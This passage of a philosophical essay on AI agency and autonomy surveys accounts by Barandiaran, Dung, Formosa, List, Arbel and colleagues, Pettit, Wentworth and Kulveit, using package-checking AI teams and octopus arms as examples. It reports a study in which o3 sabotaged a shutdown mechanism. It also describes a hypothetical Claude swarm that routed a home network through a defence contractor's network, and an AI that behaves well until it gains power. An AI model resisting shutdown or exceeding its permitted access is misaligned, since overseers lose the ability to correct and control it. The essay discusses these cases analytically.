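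Barandiaran and colleagues derive all three conditions from one definition. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any process cut off from the network would tend to run down. The network also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help keep some of those processes going. Norms follow from this, because some outcomes keep the system in existence and others threaten it, whatever an observer prefers. The definition doesn't require life, and the processes could be habits or patterns of brain activity.

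None of the four package checkers comes close. If an engineer removes one checker from the fixed vote, the other two run as before. The deciding lead's checkers exist only because the lead started them, but the lead doesn't depend on them to keep running. A wrong verdict also harms the company, not the system. The case would be a little stronger if malicious packages could wreck the servers the system ran on and the system kept itself running by refusing them, though people would still be maintaining the servers.

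A footnote in *Defining Agency* raises a further difficulty for teams with a lead, because it rules out regulation by a subsystem that acts as a central controller. The footnote's reason is that a part that follows a fixed norm, whatever state the whole is in, is really an outside constraint on the whole. A lead agent does respond to the state of its team, but the standard it applies, a correct verdict on the package, comes from its instructions.

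*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Lola S., 2024) later applied the three conditions to language models such as ChatGPT, which it called a "library-that-talks". It concluded that these models fail on individuality and normativity and partly fail on asymmetry. The finding on asymmetry is now the most dated. A model in a loop can act for hours after a single request, with each step depending on the results of earlier ones, but this doesn't give it norms of its own.

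Whether a system counts as autonomous also depends on where we draw its boundary. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) cites Fred Cummins's reply to the kitten example, which is that if we treat mother and kitten as one system, the movement has an internal source and the system meets all three conditions. Tomczyk also argues that a person working closely with a piece of software can form an autonomous agent with it, with the person supplying the intention and the values. By that reasoning, an engineer and the deciding lead might together form an autonomous agent even though the lead alone would not, much as the thermostat counts as an agent only together with its designers. If someone claims this strong kind of autonomy for an AI system, it's worth checking whether the boundary includes a human.

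### A profile in place of a verdict

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025), scores systems on five dimensions instead of giving a single yes-or-no answer. Goal-directedness is the most basic. A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them despite disturbances. It is highly goal-directed if it separately represents how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and uses both to choose.

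Autonomy is a separate dimension in this scheme. A system is minimally autonomous if it can start behaving without someone activating it. A highly autonomous system must also rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge, and learn enough to develop behaviours and goals that its designer didn't intend. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. A system has no efficacy if a person must carry out its suggestions, and little if it acts under a person's supervision or only in a virtual environment.

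The two remaining dimensions require more intelligence. Planning begins when a system learns to value actions as means to an end, such as accepting a small loss now for a larger gain later. A system with longer plans ranks higher on this dimension. Intentionality is acting for reasons. Dung proposes that a system has it if it holds beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, endorsing some and revising others, but leaves open whether a system could qualify in less demanding ways.

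Strictly speaking, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Often neither system does. For example, a fixed team with permission to block installations by itself has more efficacy than a deciding lead that can only send advice to an engineer, but the deciding lead may well plan further ahead. In that case, neither has more agency overall, and people can't settle which is "more agentic" without naming a dimension.

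A system with no goal-directedness, such as Dung's example of a pocket calculator, isn't an agent. We gain nothing by describing the calculator as wanting correct answers, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state. As wholes, the fixed vote and the scripted spawner look much like calculators, however sophisticated their checkers are.

The minimal grade of autonomy is less informative. Dung says ChatGPT fails to meet it because it does nothing until someone sends a prompt, and all four package checkers likewise wait for a package. But a developer could make any of the checkers watch continuously for new packages and start work on them unprompted. Such a small change seems unlikely to make an important difference to what kind of system it is. The high grade, with its new behaviours and goals, is much harder to reach and more worth arguing about.

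### The argument that current AI lacks autonomy

Goals of one's own are central to the argument of Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They take their standard from philosophical work on personal autonomy, the kind that some mature humans have. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Running without real-time human input is only machine autonomy. Full autonomy also requires authenticity and competency. Authenticity means that an agent's values are really its own and don't result from manipulation or oppression. Competency covers skills such as critical reflection and attitudes such as self-respect and self-trust.
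2. An autonomous agent must be able to generate, modify and prioritise its own goals.
3. It must have a genuine choice among an adequate range of worthwhile options. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a man stuck in a pit who can drink a drop of water now or later. He has a choice, but he isn't directing his own life.
4. It must be able to reflect critically on its guiding values and revise them.
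5. Current AI systems fail these requirements. They pursue objectives that people specified in advance and weigh options against criteria that people programmed. Their values come from training, and they can't critically revise them.
6. Current AI systems therefore remain near the machine end of the spectrum.

To support the fifth step, Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people who grow up under severe oppression. Such people may sincerely endorse the values that oppression gave them, but some philosophers deny that this makes them autonomous. On this view, AI systems are in a similar position because training imposes their values and they have no means of questioning them.

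The argument depends mostly on the claim about revising values. A deciding lead with many tools has far more options than the man in the pit. Formosa and colleagues would answer that real choice depends on values the chooser has critically endorsed, which again requires reflection. People also get their first values from others, so having values that came from outside can't be the problem by itself. The difference must be that people can later examine those values and change some of them.

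Formosa and colleagues do not fully support this claim. They rightly observe that a language model can produce the words "I respect myself" without having self-respect, and a model's written criticism of its own instructions would be weak evidence for the same reason. But this objection applies to only one kind of evidence for the ability. A better test would be to give a model good reasons to reject a value instilled by training, then look for a lasting change in its behavior on unrelated tasks. If the model's weights stayed frozen, the change could outlast the task only if it were kept in some stored memory.

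Formosa and colleagues also make the stronger claim that current AI lacks even basic agency, partly because it can't adapt to new contexts. Tests by Singh and colleagues contradict the point about adaptation, since models often adapted to changes that nobody had told them about. But the goal stayed the same throughout those tests, so the results don't bear on the argument about goals and values.

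### The argument that AI could have free will

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) sets a lower bar and reaches a more favourable conclusion. List takes three conditions to be jointly necessary and sufficient for free will, perhaps with some fine-tuning. The system must be an intentional agent, meaning that it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must sometimes have alternative courses of action open to it. And those beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does.

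Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, List tests each condition by asking what best explains the system's behaviour. If treating the system as an agent with beliefs and goals explains its behaviour well, that is evidence that it is one. A lower-level explanation doesn't count against this. Neurons also explain what people do, but we still need someone's intentions to explain why they voted as they did.

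Critics doubt that language models have stable beliefs, because a model may answer the same question differently when someone rephrases it. In response, List argues that accurate internal representations would help a system solve many problems, so training might well produce them. He cites evidence that some units inside language models encode places and dates. Whether a particular system has beliefs is then largely an empirical matter.

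On List's account, a computer running a deterministic program can meet the condition about alternatives, even though its exact internal state fixes what it does next, because having alternatives depends on the level of description. Suppose a deciding lead has noticed a suspicious installation script and hasn't yet decided what to do. Many exact states of the machine fit that description, and some may lead it to start one checker while others lead it to start two. Both actions are possible given the description we use to explain its choice. The same argument allows people to have alternatives even if physics is deterministic, so anyone who rejects it for computers would need another way to defend human choice in that case.

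Causal control requires that the lead wouldn't have started the checker if it hadn't judged the script suspicious, and that it would have started one in other similar circumstances if it had made the same judgement. We could test this by replacing the script with a harmless one and keeping the number of files the same. The deciding lead should behave differently, while the scripted spawner would start as many checkers as before. The rule "one checker per file" fully explains the spawner's behaviour, so attributing beliefs and choices to it would add nothing to the explanation.

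List disagrees with Formosa and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. List says free will does not require control over everything that shaped one's preferences, because no human could meet that requirement. Values that come from training therefore do not rule out free will in his sense. A deciding lead could have free will as List defines it, which concerns control over actions, and still lack the autonomy that Formosa and colleagues describe, which concerns whether its values are its own.

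Formosa and colleagues disagree with List about whether an AI system's goals are real. Formosa and colleagues consider them more apparent than real because designers specified them. List would take the success of explanations that mention goals as evidence that the goals exist. List's view is stronger. When a model finds one route to a result blocked and works out another, it's hard to explain the second route without mentioning the result, regardless of who chose that result.

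### Applying the accounts to the four package checkers

The table covers the case where each system runs overnight on a job that the company requested and can withdraw, and where nobody can intervene except by shutting the system down. Each entry describes the system as a whole, and several are judgement calls.

| What the account asks | Fixed vote | Fixed team with a lead | Scripted spawner | Deciding lead |
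|---|---|---|---|---|
| What role does the user have? | Observer (level 5) | Observer (level 5) | Observer (level 5) | Observer (level 5) |
| Does anyone retain authority over it? | Yes: delegated, but below the minimum for an agent | Yes: probably a delegated agent | Yes: delegated, but below the minimum for an agent | Yes: probably a delegated agent |
| Do its norms arise from itself? | No | No | No | No |
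| What is its agency profile? | No goal-directedness, so not an agent | Goal-directed, with some planning; waits for a request | No goal-directedness, so not an agent | Goal-directed, with more planning; waits for a request |
| Can it critically revise its own values? | No | Not on current evidence | No | Not on current evidence |
| Does it have choice and control over its actions? | No | Probably, through its lead | No | Probably |

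The fixed vote's result in the first row is generous, because the vote involves no user but also does none of the long-range planning that the essay describes at level 5. The accounts mostly distinguish systems with a lead from systems without one. Creating subagents affects only the profile, and only because the deciding lead has more to plan.

A manager might call the deciding lead autonomous because nobody intervened all night. A lawyer might disagree because the company could have withdrawn the job at any moment, and a philosopher might disagree because the lead never questioned whether checking packages was worth doing. All three can accept every entry in the table, since each is using "autonomous" in the sense given by a different row. Their argument should end once each of them says which row they mean.

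Most disputes over whether a system is autonomous are probably of this kind, but some would remain even if people agreed on a standard. People who all used the standard of Formosa and colleagues could still disagree about whether a particular model can revise its values, which is a question for experiments. They could also disagree about whether to assess each model or the whole system. Each checker in the fixed vote might have choice and control in List's sense, since it is a model that reads a package and reaches a judgement, even if the system made up of the three checkers and the vote count does not.

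## When many parts make one agent

A system of several models can be autonomous as a whole only if the whole is an agent, so we need a way to tell one agent from several. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) look for a way to do this because they think courts will soon need it. Their main example is a crime that nobody seems to have meant to commit.

In a hypothetical case set in 2030, someone accepts an offer from a future version of Anthropic's Claude to speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network's performance, and others consult a service built on an OpenAI GPT model. A group of small, cheap Qwen models examines the router and nearby access points, and the household's Alexa joins in. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network.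 By then the Qwen models no longer exist. The logs show that a particular build of Claude authorised one of the routes, but nobody can say whose Claude it was.

We could count the eighteen Claudes as one agent because they started out identical, or as eighteen because each had its own task and memory. The GPT models might be separate because another company made them, or part of the same agent because they were working on the same plan.

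### Counting by beliefs and goals

Arbel and colleagues propose counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and goals. They adapt an idea they trace to John Locke, that mental states belong to the same thinker if they work together to produce actions. For example, a person's belief that it's raining combines with their own wish to stay dry, not a stranger's, to make them take an umbrella. The method uses only behaviour, so it doesn't require anything to be conscious.

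They illustrate it with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty, and the law has to treat the twins as two agents. If instead both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes, or give Betty all her property so that no court can seize it. Because the twins now share their goals, the law can deter them only by punishing both for what either does, which means treating them as one agent.

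Exact copies of a model could still be rivals if each copy's goal is to be the one that helps the user. Philosophers call this kind of goal indexical, because it refers to whoever has it. If each copy's goal is instead that the user gets faster internet, any copy's success counts as success for all of them.

There is a little evidence about where real models draw this line. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risk, found that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early runs. The model resisted less when the prompt asked it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt warned that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. That is possible, but a model might also react to such a dramatic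 warning for other reasons.

The causal test for agents can count two agents that share a goal as one. Kenton and colleagues regarded this as a mistake, but it could be the right answer for someone deciding whom to punish, because the number of agents partly depends on why we are counting.

Arbel and colleagues think the method fails in practice for swarms, because the bundles are too hard to find. Copies with the same weights may have different instructions, while models from different companies may pursue a single plan. An instance may last only a few minutes. A long-running agent may have its weights, instructions and memories replaced one after another, and we have no rule for deciding when the original agent has gone. Copying makes this harder, because a developer can copy the weights alone, the weights and the instructions, or the whole conversation so far.

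Behaviour is also weak evidence about goals. One package checker might read an installation script while another traces a server's address, even though both are trying to reach the correct verdict. Two others might both answer "safe", one because it read the code carefully and the other because its goal was to finish.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose avoiding the counting problem by creating a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". It could own property, make contracts and be sued, like an ordinary company. Identifiable people would own it and AI systems would run it.

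The human owner would give an AI manager a private digital key, and the law would treat anything signed with that key as the corporation's act. The manager could issue tokens with narrower powers, such as one that lets one of the seventeen copies inspect the network settings but not change them, and one that lets another spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check the token against a public registry and wouldn't need to know which copy it was dealing with, or whether it had dealt with the same one yesterday.

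This would solve what Arbel and colleagues call the thin problem of identity, tracing an AI's action to a responsible human. They also want to solve the thick problem, finding the units that have coherent goals and will respond to rewards and penalties. To do this, they would have the corporation hold the money and computing power that an AI needs to achieve almost anything. If one of its AIs caused harm, a court could take some of those resources, leaving the AIs in charge with less to pursue their goals.

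The manager would therefore have a strong reason to be careful with the key. Suppose it wants to book the user a flight to Istanbul, and another instance, which has instructions to book Copenhagen, offers to help. The manager might let that instance research taxis to the airport but not touch the bank account. It would give broad powers only to AIs it was confident shared its goals. Corporations whose managers misjudged this would run out of money and close. Over time, the surviving corporations would be those that behaved like single agents with coherent goals.

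The legal half of the proposal would work immediately, because a signed action belongs to the corporation however many instances took part. The claim about coherent goals is a prediction and is less secure, because it relies on badly run corporations failing, and one of them might cause far more damage than its assets could cover. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for owners, at least initially, though courts could still hold owners personally responsible in cases such as fraud. The threat of losing resources also does little to deter an AI that expects to finish its task before any court can act. This is less of a problem if a long-lived manager has to answer for its short-lived helpers.

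They also consider an AI that behaves well only until it has enough power to stop doing so. They respond that authorities could at least see an A-corp's wealth and confiscate it, and that other A-corps would have an interest in defending the system they traded under. That seems reasonable for an AI somewhat stronger than its rivals, but less so for one much stronger than all of them.

An A-corp would give the agents in a swarm a reason to organise themselves into a single agent, though we couldn't use it to count the agents in the swarm. Arbel and colleagues expect that the corporation's goals will usually match those of its top managers, which raises the question of whether the corporation is an agent in addition to its managers or just a legal name for what they do.

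### What a group needs in order to be an agent

Philosophers had already been debating the same question about human groups. The best-known defence of the view that groups can be agents comes from Philip Pettit and Christian List, whose account of free will the previous section covered. List (2021) points out in *Group agency and artificial intelligence* that corporations and AI systems raise similar problems because both can be goal-directed agents without being human. A team of models is both a group and an AI system.

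On List and Pettit's account, an agent needs beliefs about its surroundings, goals, and the ability to act on its surroundings to achieve those goals (summarized in Moen, 2023, *Groups as fictional agents*, which argues against the account). A group is an agent if the group itself meets these conditions and is reasonably rational. *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend, 2013) lists Pettit's standards of rationality: an agent's beliefs should fit the evidence, its beliefs and goals shouldn't contradict one another, and it should tend to act in ways that serve its goals if its beliefs are true.

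Consistency is the hard part for groups, because a group can contradict itself even when every member is consistent. List and Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma.

### Three checkers and a contradiction

Suppose a company refuses a software package only if its installation script does two things. Let p be the claim that the script reads stored passwords, and q the claim that it sends data to an outside server. Three checkers examine the script:

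| | p: reads passwords | q: sends data out | p and q: refuse the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checker 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Checker 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each checker's row is consistent, but the majority answers, taken together, are not. The majority answers are that the script reads passwords, that it sends data out, and that it doesn't do both. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts, where most judges can find that there was a contract, and most can find that the defendant broke it, while most also find the defendant not liable.

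A cleverer voting rule won't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure for combining judgements on connected claims like these can meet all of the following conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure accepts any combination of judgements, as long as each member's own judgements are complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: every member's judgements have equal weight.
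- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a claim depends only on the members' judgements on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgements are complete and consistent.

The proof for our three checkers runs as follows. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that whether the group accepts a claim depends only on how many checkers support it, by the same rule for every claim. Three claims in the example have exactly two supporters: p, q, and "not both p and q". If two supporters are enough for acceptance, the group accepts all three claims and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, the group rejects all three. Because its judgements must be complete, it then has to accept the negation of each, and so contradicts itself by accepting both "not p" and "both p and q".

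To avoid this problem, a group has to give up one of the conditions. It can drop anonymity and let one member decide everything. It can drop completeness, for instance by accepting only claims that every member accepts, but then it has no opinion about this package. Or it can drop systematicity and treat some claims differently from others.

In premise-based voting, the last route, the checkers vote on p and on q, and the program works out the verdict from the results. In the example, the company refuses the package. Under conclusion-based voting, the checkers vote only on the verdict, and the company installs the package. So the same three opinions can lead to opposite actions, depending on the procedure.

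We can compare the two procedures if we suppose that each checker is right about each claim 80% of the time and that all errors are independent. A majority is then right about a single claim 89.6% of the time, as with the fixed vote earlier. If a package really does both things, premise-based voting catches it with probability 0.896², or about 80%. A single checker recognises both with probability 0.8², or 0.64, so conclusion-based voting catches the package with probability

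0.64³ + 3 × 0.64² × 0.36 ≈ 0.705

However, if the script reads passwords but sends nothing out, premise-based voting wrongly refuses the package 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for conclusion-based voting. A company that worries more about stolen passwords than about delays should probably accept the extra refusals.

### Does the group have a mind of its own?

Premise-based voting can even produce a verdict that every member rejects. Suppose the company adds a third condition, that the package's documentation doesn't mention the data transfer. If each checker accepts two of the three claims and doubts a different one, all three want to install the package. But each claim has a two-to-one majority, so the program refuses the package.

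List and Pettit conclude from results like this that a group can have beliefs its members lack. To keep its judgements consistent, the group can't copy the majority on every question, and they think this gives it a surprising degree of autonomy from its members. A group could have a lot of this autonomy and still have no control over the goal or the procedure its designers gave it.

The argument shows that we can't always infer a group's judgement on a claim from its members' judgements on the same claim, but it doesn't show that the group is an agent. Premise-based voting fails the adaptation condition for functional agency, just as the ordinary fixed vote does.

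*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) disputes a different step. List and Pettit infer that facts about group agents don't readily reduce to facts about their members, and that nobody could predict a group's attitudes from those of its members. The article argues that neither conclusion follows. The package example supports this criticism, because anyone who knew the voting rule and all the checkers' answers on p and q could predict the verdict with certainty, though not from a single column of the table.

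Townsend raises a puzzle about how a group agent could form. A television station asks three viewers whether it should drop *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men* one evening to show Olympic diving. Most would drop one of the shows, but most would keep *Game of Thrones* and most would keep *Mad Men*. These answers are inconsistent in the same way as the checkers', but nobody needs to fix them, because the viewers aren't trying to do anything together. Inconsistency seems to be a problem only for a group that already has to act as a unit, and a group that could decide to start reasoning as a unit would seem to be an agent already.

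Pettit answers that the members can share a purpose before the group has a mind. Each member intends that they promote the purpose together, intends to do a share of the work, does so because the others seem to intend the same, and knows that all this is common knowledge. Townsend thinks this explains why the members would want consistent group judgements but not how the group could respond. Townsend tentatively suggests that a group's status also depends on how others in a wider community treat it.

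The puzzle is easier for AI teams. When a team decides by a fixed vote among checkers, its designers supplied both the purpose and the procedure, and the checkers needn't know that the others exist. If a lead agent makes the decisions, that agent exists before the team does. But a team that gets its unity from its designers depends on them much as a thermostat depends on its designers.

### Groups that only have a spokesman

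Pettit contrasts his view with an older one associated with Thomas Hobbes. On that view, a group becomes an agent when its members authorise a person or a small committee to speak and act for all of them. Pettit calls this "redundant realism". As Townsend reports, the complaint is that whatever we say about such a group is "already expressible in individual-level language". If a club lets its chairman decide everything, "the club wants a new hall" means that the chairman wants one and the members go along with it. (Pettit also rejects the opposite idea, linked to Hegel, that some force over and above the members brings the group to life.)

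A lead agent with obedient subagents closely resembles a group with a spokesman. In the fixed team, "the team thinks the package is unsafe" means the lead has read the reports and reached that conclusion. The comparison works even better for the deciding lead, which also chose the subagents and wrote their instructions, and for an A-corp whose manager holds the only key.

The lead still decides what the team does, even when it learns from its subagents. A minister may know nothing about bridges beyond what is in an engineers' briefing, but the minister still decides whether to build one. Likewise, the subagents' reports influence the lead's beliefs, which then determine what the team does.

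Such a team can become more than its lead in at least two ways. One is for the subagents to act on information the lead never sees. Suppose one checker can quarantine files, another can block servers, and each reports only "done" to the lead. If the company then asks why the team blocked a particular server, the lead's beliefs won't explain it, because the explanation will be spread across several instances, much as control in an octopus is spread across its arms.

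The other is for a rule to bind the lead. The designers might require it to accept any claim that two checkers support and to give whatever verdict follows. It would then have to refuse the package in the example even if it agreed with Checker 2, so it would be announcing the result of a procedure rather than its own opinion.

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, allows a group agent to follow either an authorised spokesperson or a "constructed voice", which is roughly a position that the members' procedures produce. So the charge of redundancy implies only that we learn nothing extra by calling a group with a spokesperson an agent, not that it isn't one. Pettit also requires that the members go along with the arrangement intentionally, though not always voluntarily, and that the group be able to make and keep commitments. Subagents that can understand an instruction might meet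 the first requirement. A team whose instances all vanish at the end of each task would struggle to meet the second unless something lasting, such as a company's records, carried its commitments forward.

If a team is redundant in Pettit's sense, we can find out how autonomous it is by examining the lead. Subagents add to what the lead can achieve, but they don't supply a separate will. We still need to test whether the lead steers a given team, because an organisation chart shows only who is supposed to be in charge.

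### Group agents as useful fictions

Moen thinks no group is really an agent. The argument starts from Daniel Dennett's principle of parsimony, that we should attribute no more intelligence to a system than we need to explain its behaviour. List and Pettit also accept this principle, so the dispute is over whether we can explain what groups do in terms of individuals alone.

Talk of group agents can still be useful, and Moen adopts three uses that Pettit identified. It can be shorthand, as when someone says that a party "believes" something and means that its leading members do. It can make collective decisions seem more significant and legitimate, as when a ruler or an assembly speaks for the state. It can also help with prediction. Scholars of international relations often model countries as agents with desires and beliefs about their rivals, though most don't think a country literally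 has either.

Moen accepts the impossibility theorem but denies that it puts the group in control. Individuals keep control because someone decides which questions to put to a vote, and because members can misreport what they think. In the package example, the choice of questions settles the outcome.

Checker 3, for example, believes that the script sends data out but doesn't read passwords, so it thinks the company should install the package. If it answers honestly under premise-based voting, the company refuses the package. If it says no to both questions, only Checker 1 still says the script sends data out, and the company installs the package. Checker 3 can work this out without knowing how the others will vote, because denying a claim never makes a refusal more likely. Checker 2 can do the same. If both do, premise-based voting gives the same result as conclusion-based voting, and if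 the package is malicious, their dishonest answers have led the company to install it. Moen adds that such strategic behaviour can stop a group from forming true beliefs, which also makes the fiction less useful for prediction.

Moen's argument is weaker for some AI teams than for human committees. Committee members usually care about the result, but a model instance that answers two factual questions without knowing how the answers will be used may have no reason to misreport them. In the fixed vote, the designer who chose the questions and the counting rule is then in control. In a team with a deciding lead, the lead chooses the questions. Both cases fit Moen's claim that individuals hold control, but the individual in control isn't always a member of the group.

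Realists can reply that explaining something at one level doesn't make a higher-level explanation false. List argues in *Group agency and social ontology* that good social science often has to attribute beliefs and goals to groups, even though group agency has "individualistic" foundations. The reply resembles his argument about neurons and intentions. If a company replaced all three of its checkers with another developer's models, the description "This system refuses packages that steal passwords" might still predict most of the system's verdicts, while a detailed account of the old checkers would be useless.

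This is a good reply to the claim that only individual-level explanations are worth having, but it doesn't establish that the group is an agent, because the same is true of a thermostat. Its owner could replace every part, and "it keeps the room at 20 degrees" would still predict what it does. Realists need a group that also changes its approach when the old one fails, and for which no single member's beliefs and goals explain the change. The reweighted vote from earlier meets these requirements to a small degree. A team whose lead makes all the decisions doesn't meet them, and Moen's view fits that team well.

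### Committees of subagents

If we count agents by coherent goals, we still have to decide how coherent the goals must be. A common standard in economics and AI research is that an agent should have a utility function, which scores every outcome so that the agent always prefers the one with the higher score. Several theorems appear to show that a system without a utility function will waste resources or let others exploit it. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* describes systems without a utility function that do neither.

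Wentworth's example is a choice of pizza toppings. The chooser prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps whichever it already has. It isn't indifferent between the two, because an indifferent chooser would be willing to swap back and forth for free. Its choices aren't irrational either, because it never trades its way back to something it gave up, so nobody can make money by selling it a series of swaps.

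No single score captures these preferences, but a committee of two does. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms:

| Pizza | Pepperoni member's score | Mushroom member's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee makes a swap only if neither score falls. It will go from cheese to pepperoni, and from pepperoni to pepperoni and mushroom together, but one member will always veto a swap between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles if every member has a veto. The minimum number of members is the order dimension of the preferences, which is two here.

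Wentworth's main real example is markets. A market as a whole generally has no utility function, even though economists treat markets as models of efficiency. What it will buy depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, which depends on what has happened before. Wentworth suggests that human minds may work in a similar way. His argument assumes that outcomes are certain, and he leaves extending it to uncertain outcomes as an open problem.

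The result requires the veto. Suppose three checkers decide by majority whether to install, quarantine or refuse a package. The first ranks the options install, quarantine, refuse; the second ranks them quarantine, refuse, install; and the third ranks them refuse, install, quarantine. A majority then prefers installing to quarantining, quarantining to refusing, and refusing to installing. This group could keep switching from one option to the next without settling, and no committee with vetoes can represent it.

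These subagents are parts of a mathematical description and need not match the parts of a machine. We would need a committee of two to describe a single model that kept whichever topping it had. Seventeen copies of Claude with identical preferences over outcomes would need only one member, and Arbel and colleagues would also count them as one. The order dimension is therefore the number of separate sets of goals we need to explain what a system does, however many instances are running.

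A later post, *Why Not Subagents?*, argues that such committees won't stay divided. In its example, John and David both like sausage pizza best and cheese least. In between, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Each will therefore veto some swaps the other wants. But suppose they don't yet know which swap they will be able to make: mushroom for anchovy, which David wants, or anchovy for pepperoni, which John wants. If the two are equally likely, both do better on average by agreeing in advance to allow either. John loses the difference between mushroom and anchovy in one case but gains the larger difference between pepperoni and anchovy in the other, and a similar calculation works for David. Once they have agreed, they act as if they had a single ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above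 mushroom.

If this is right, a group of agents with partly conflicting goals has a reason to become more like one agent. To do so, the agents must be able to make binding agreements, which the checkers in a fixed vote can't do because they can't communicate with one another.

### The search for a mathematics of agents made of agents

Wentworth's committees are a special case of agents composed of other agents. Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, wants a general theory of such agents, which also include companies made of departments and departments made of people. He calls the larger agent a superagent and its parts subagents. A system has this structure if it helps to explain both the whole and its parts in terms of beliefs and goals. By this test, an ant colony might well be a superagent, but a crowd in a shopping centre probably isn't.

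A superagent doesn't have to be more powerful than its parts. Kulveit gives the example of a university's tea appreciation society, which has some goals of its own but far less agency than any of its members.

Kulveit thinks that no existing mathematics describes such systems well, and that a theory that did would have to meet three requirements. First, it should use the same kind of object at every level, so that agents combine to make another agent. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails this requirement. Second, it should be able to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and superagents that gain agency as their members lose it. Third, its objects should have something like beliefs and goals. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes both perception and action in terms of beliefs, comes closer than most. Kulveit compares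 the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists each understood part of it but had no common language.

Very few people are working on this. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers work in a wider area that includes Kulveit's project. One reason to want such a theory is that informal descriptions conflict. *A Phylogeny of Agents* gives the example of a company staffed entirely by AI systems, which we could describe as a market, a system for making predictions, or a single maximiser of some goal. The company might look safe under one description and dangerous under another.

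A reviewer of Kulveit's post sketched part of a possible theory, in which a decision shows intent if it is the uniquely best choice for some combination of beliefs and goals. Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin to decide what to do. Each might have a good reason, since a player in a game such as matching pennies may want to be unpredictable. But the pair shows no intent, because whatever goal we attribute to it, some definite pair of actions would serve that goal at least as well. If both agents choose definite actions, the pair can show collective intent too. The model is very simple, as the reviewer says, but it allows the members of a group to be agents when the group isn't.

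One commenter on the post objects that most components aren't agents. The commenter thinks a collection of agents is a poor model of the human mind, and one more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. On this view, advanced AI systems will have separate components with different abilities, but describing those components as having goals won't help. Kulveit, by contrast, expects that we could reasonably model both human minds and the first human-level AI systems as composites.

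The objection is stronger for what goes on inside a single model than for a team of models. A checker that reads a script, runs it in a test environment and changes its plan when something odd happens is a good candidate for an agent in its own right. But an instance that a lead starts only to count the files in a folder is not, even if it runs on the same model, because we could replace it with one line of ordinary code without changing how the team behaves.

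## Autonomy in a fixed distributed structure: octopus arms and layered robots

Biologists and philosophers have argued for years about whether an octopus's arm might have something like a mind of its own. The arms do a great deal without detailed instructions from the brain. But an octopus can't add arms to suit a task, so in the terms used for AI teams it has a fixed structure. Some robots from the 1980s have a similar design and are easier to study because their builder published the wiring.

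### What an arm can do by itself

| Part of the nervous system | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Eight arms | 350 million |
| Two optic lobes, which process what the eyes see | 120–180 million |
| Central brain | 45–50 million |

*Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (Carls-Diamante, 2022) estimates that an octopus has about 500 million neurons, similar to a dog. Its estimates don't add up exactly, but they all put roughly 60% to 70% of the neurons in the arms. A single arm has about 44 million, almost as many as the central brain. Yet only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the optic lobes and the arms. That is one fibre for about every 12,000 neurons in the arms, so much of what the suckers detect probably never reaches the brain.

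Severed arms also provide evidence of independence. In experiments that C. H. Fraser Rowell published in 1963, the suckers gripped whatever touched them for up to three hours after amputation, and they gripped harder than in an intact animal. When Rowell pricked a freshly severed arm with a needle, the skin flinched and the whole arm pulled away. The arm also bent and pushed out its suckers in a way likely to bring them into contact with the needle.

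Severed arms can also make more complicated movements. An octopus normally reaches for something by forming a bend near the base of the arm and sending it towards the tip like a wave. Researchers can produce almost the same movement in a severed arm by stimulating its nerve cord, so the pattern must be stored in the arm. The brain seems to select and start the movement, and the arm supplies the details.

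Fetching food is harder than reaching for it, because an arm without bones could bend anywhere. Sumbre, Fiorito and colleagues (2006), in *Octopuses Use a Human-like Strategy to Control Precise Point-to-Point Arm Movements*, found that octopuses and people solve this problem in similar ways. The octopus stiffens its arm into segments with temporary joints. Two waves of muscle activity travel towards each other along the arm, and a joint forms where they collide. If one wave starts at the base of the arm, the other starts where the suckers grip the food, and both travel at the same speed, the "elbow" will form halfway along whatever length of arm is in use, and the brain doesn't have to work out where to put it.

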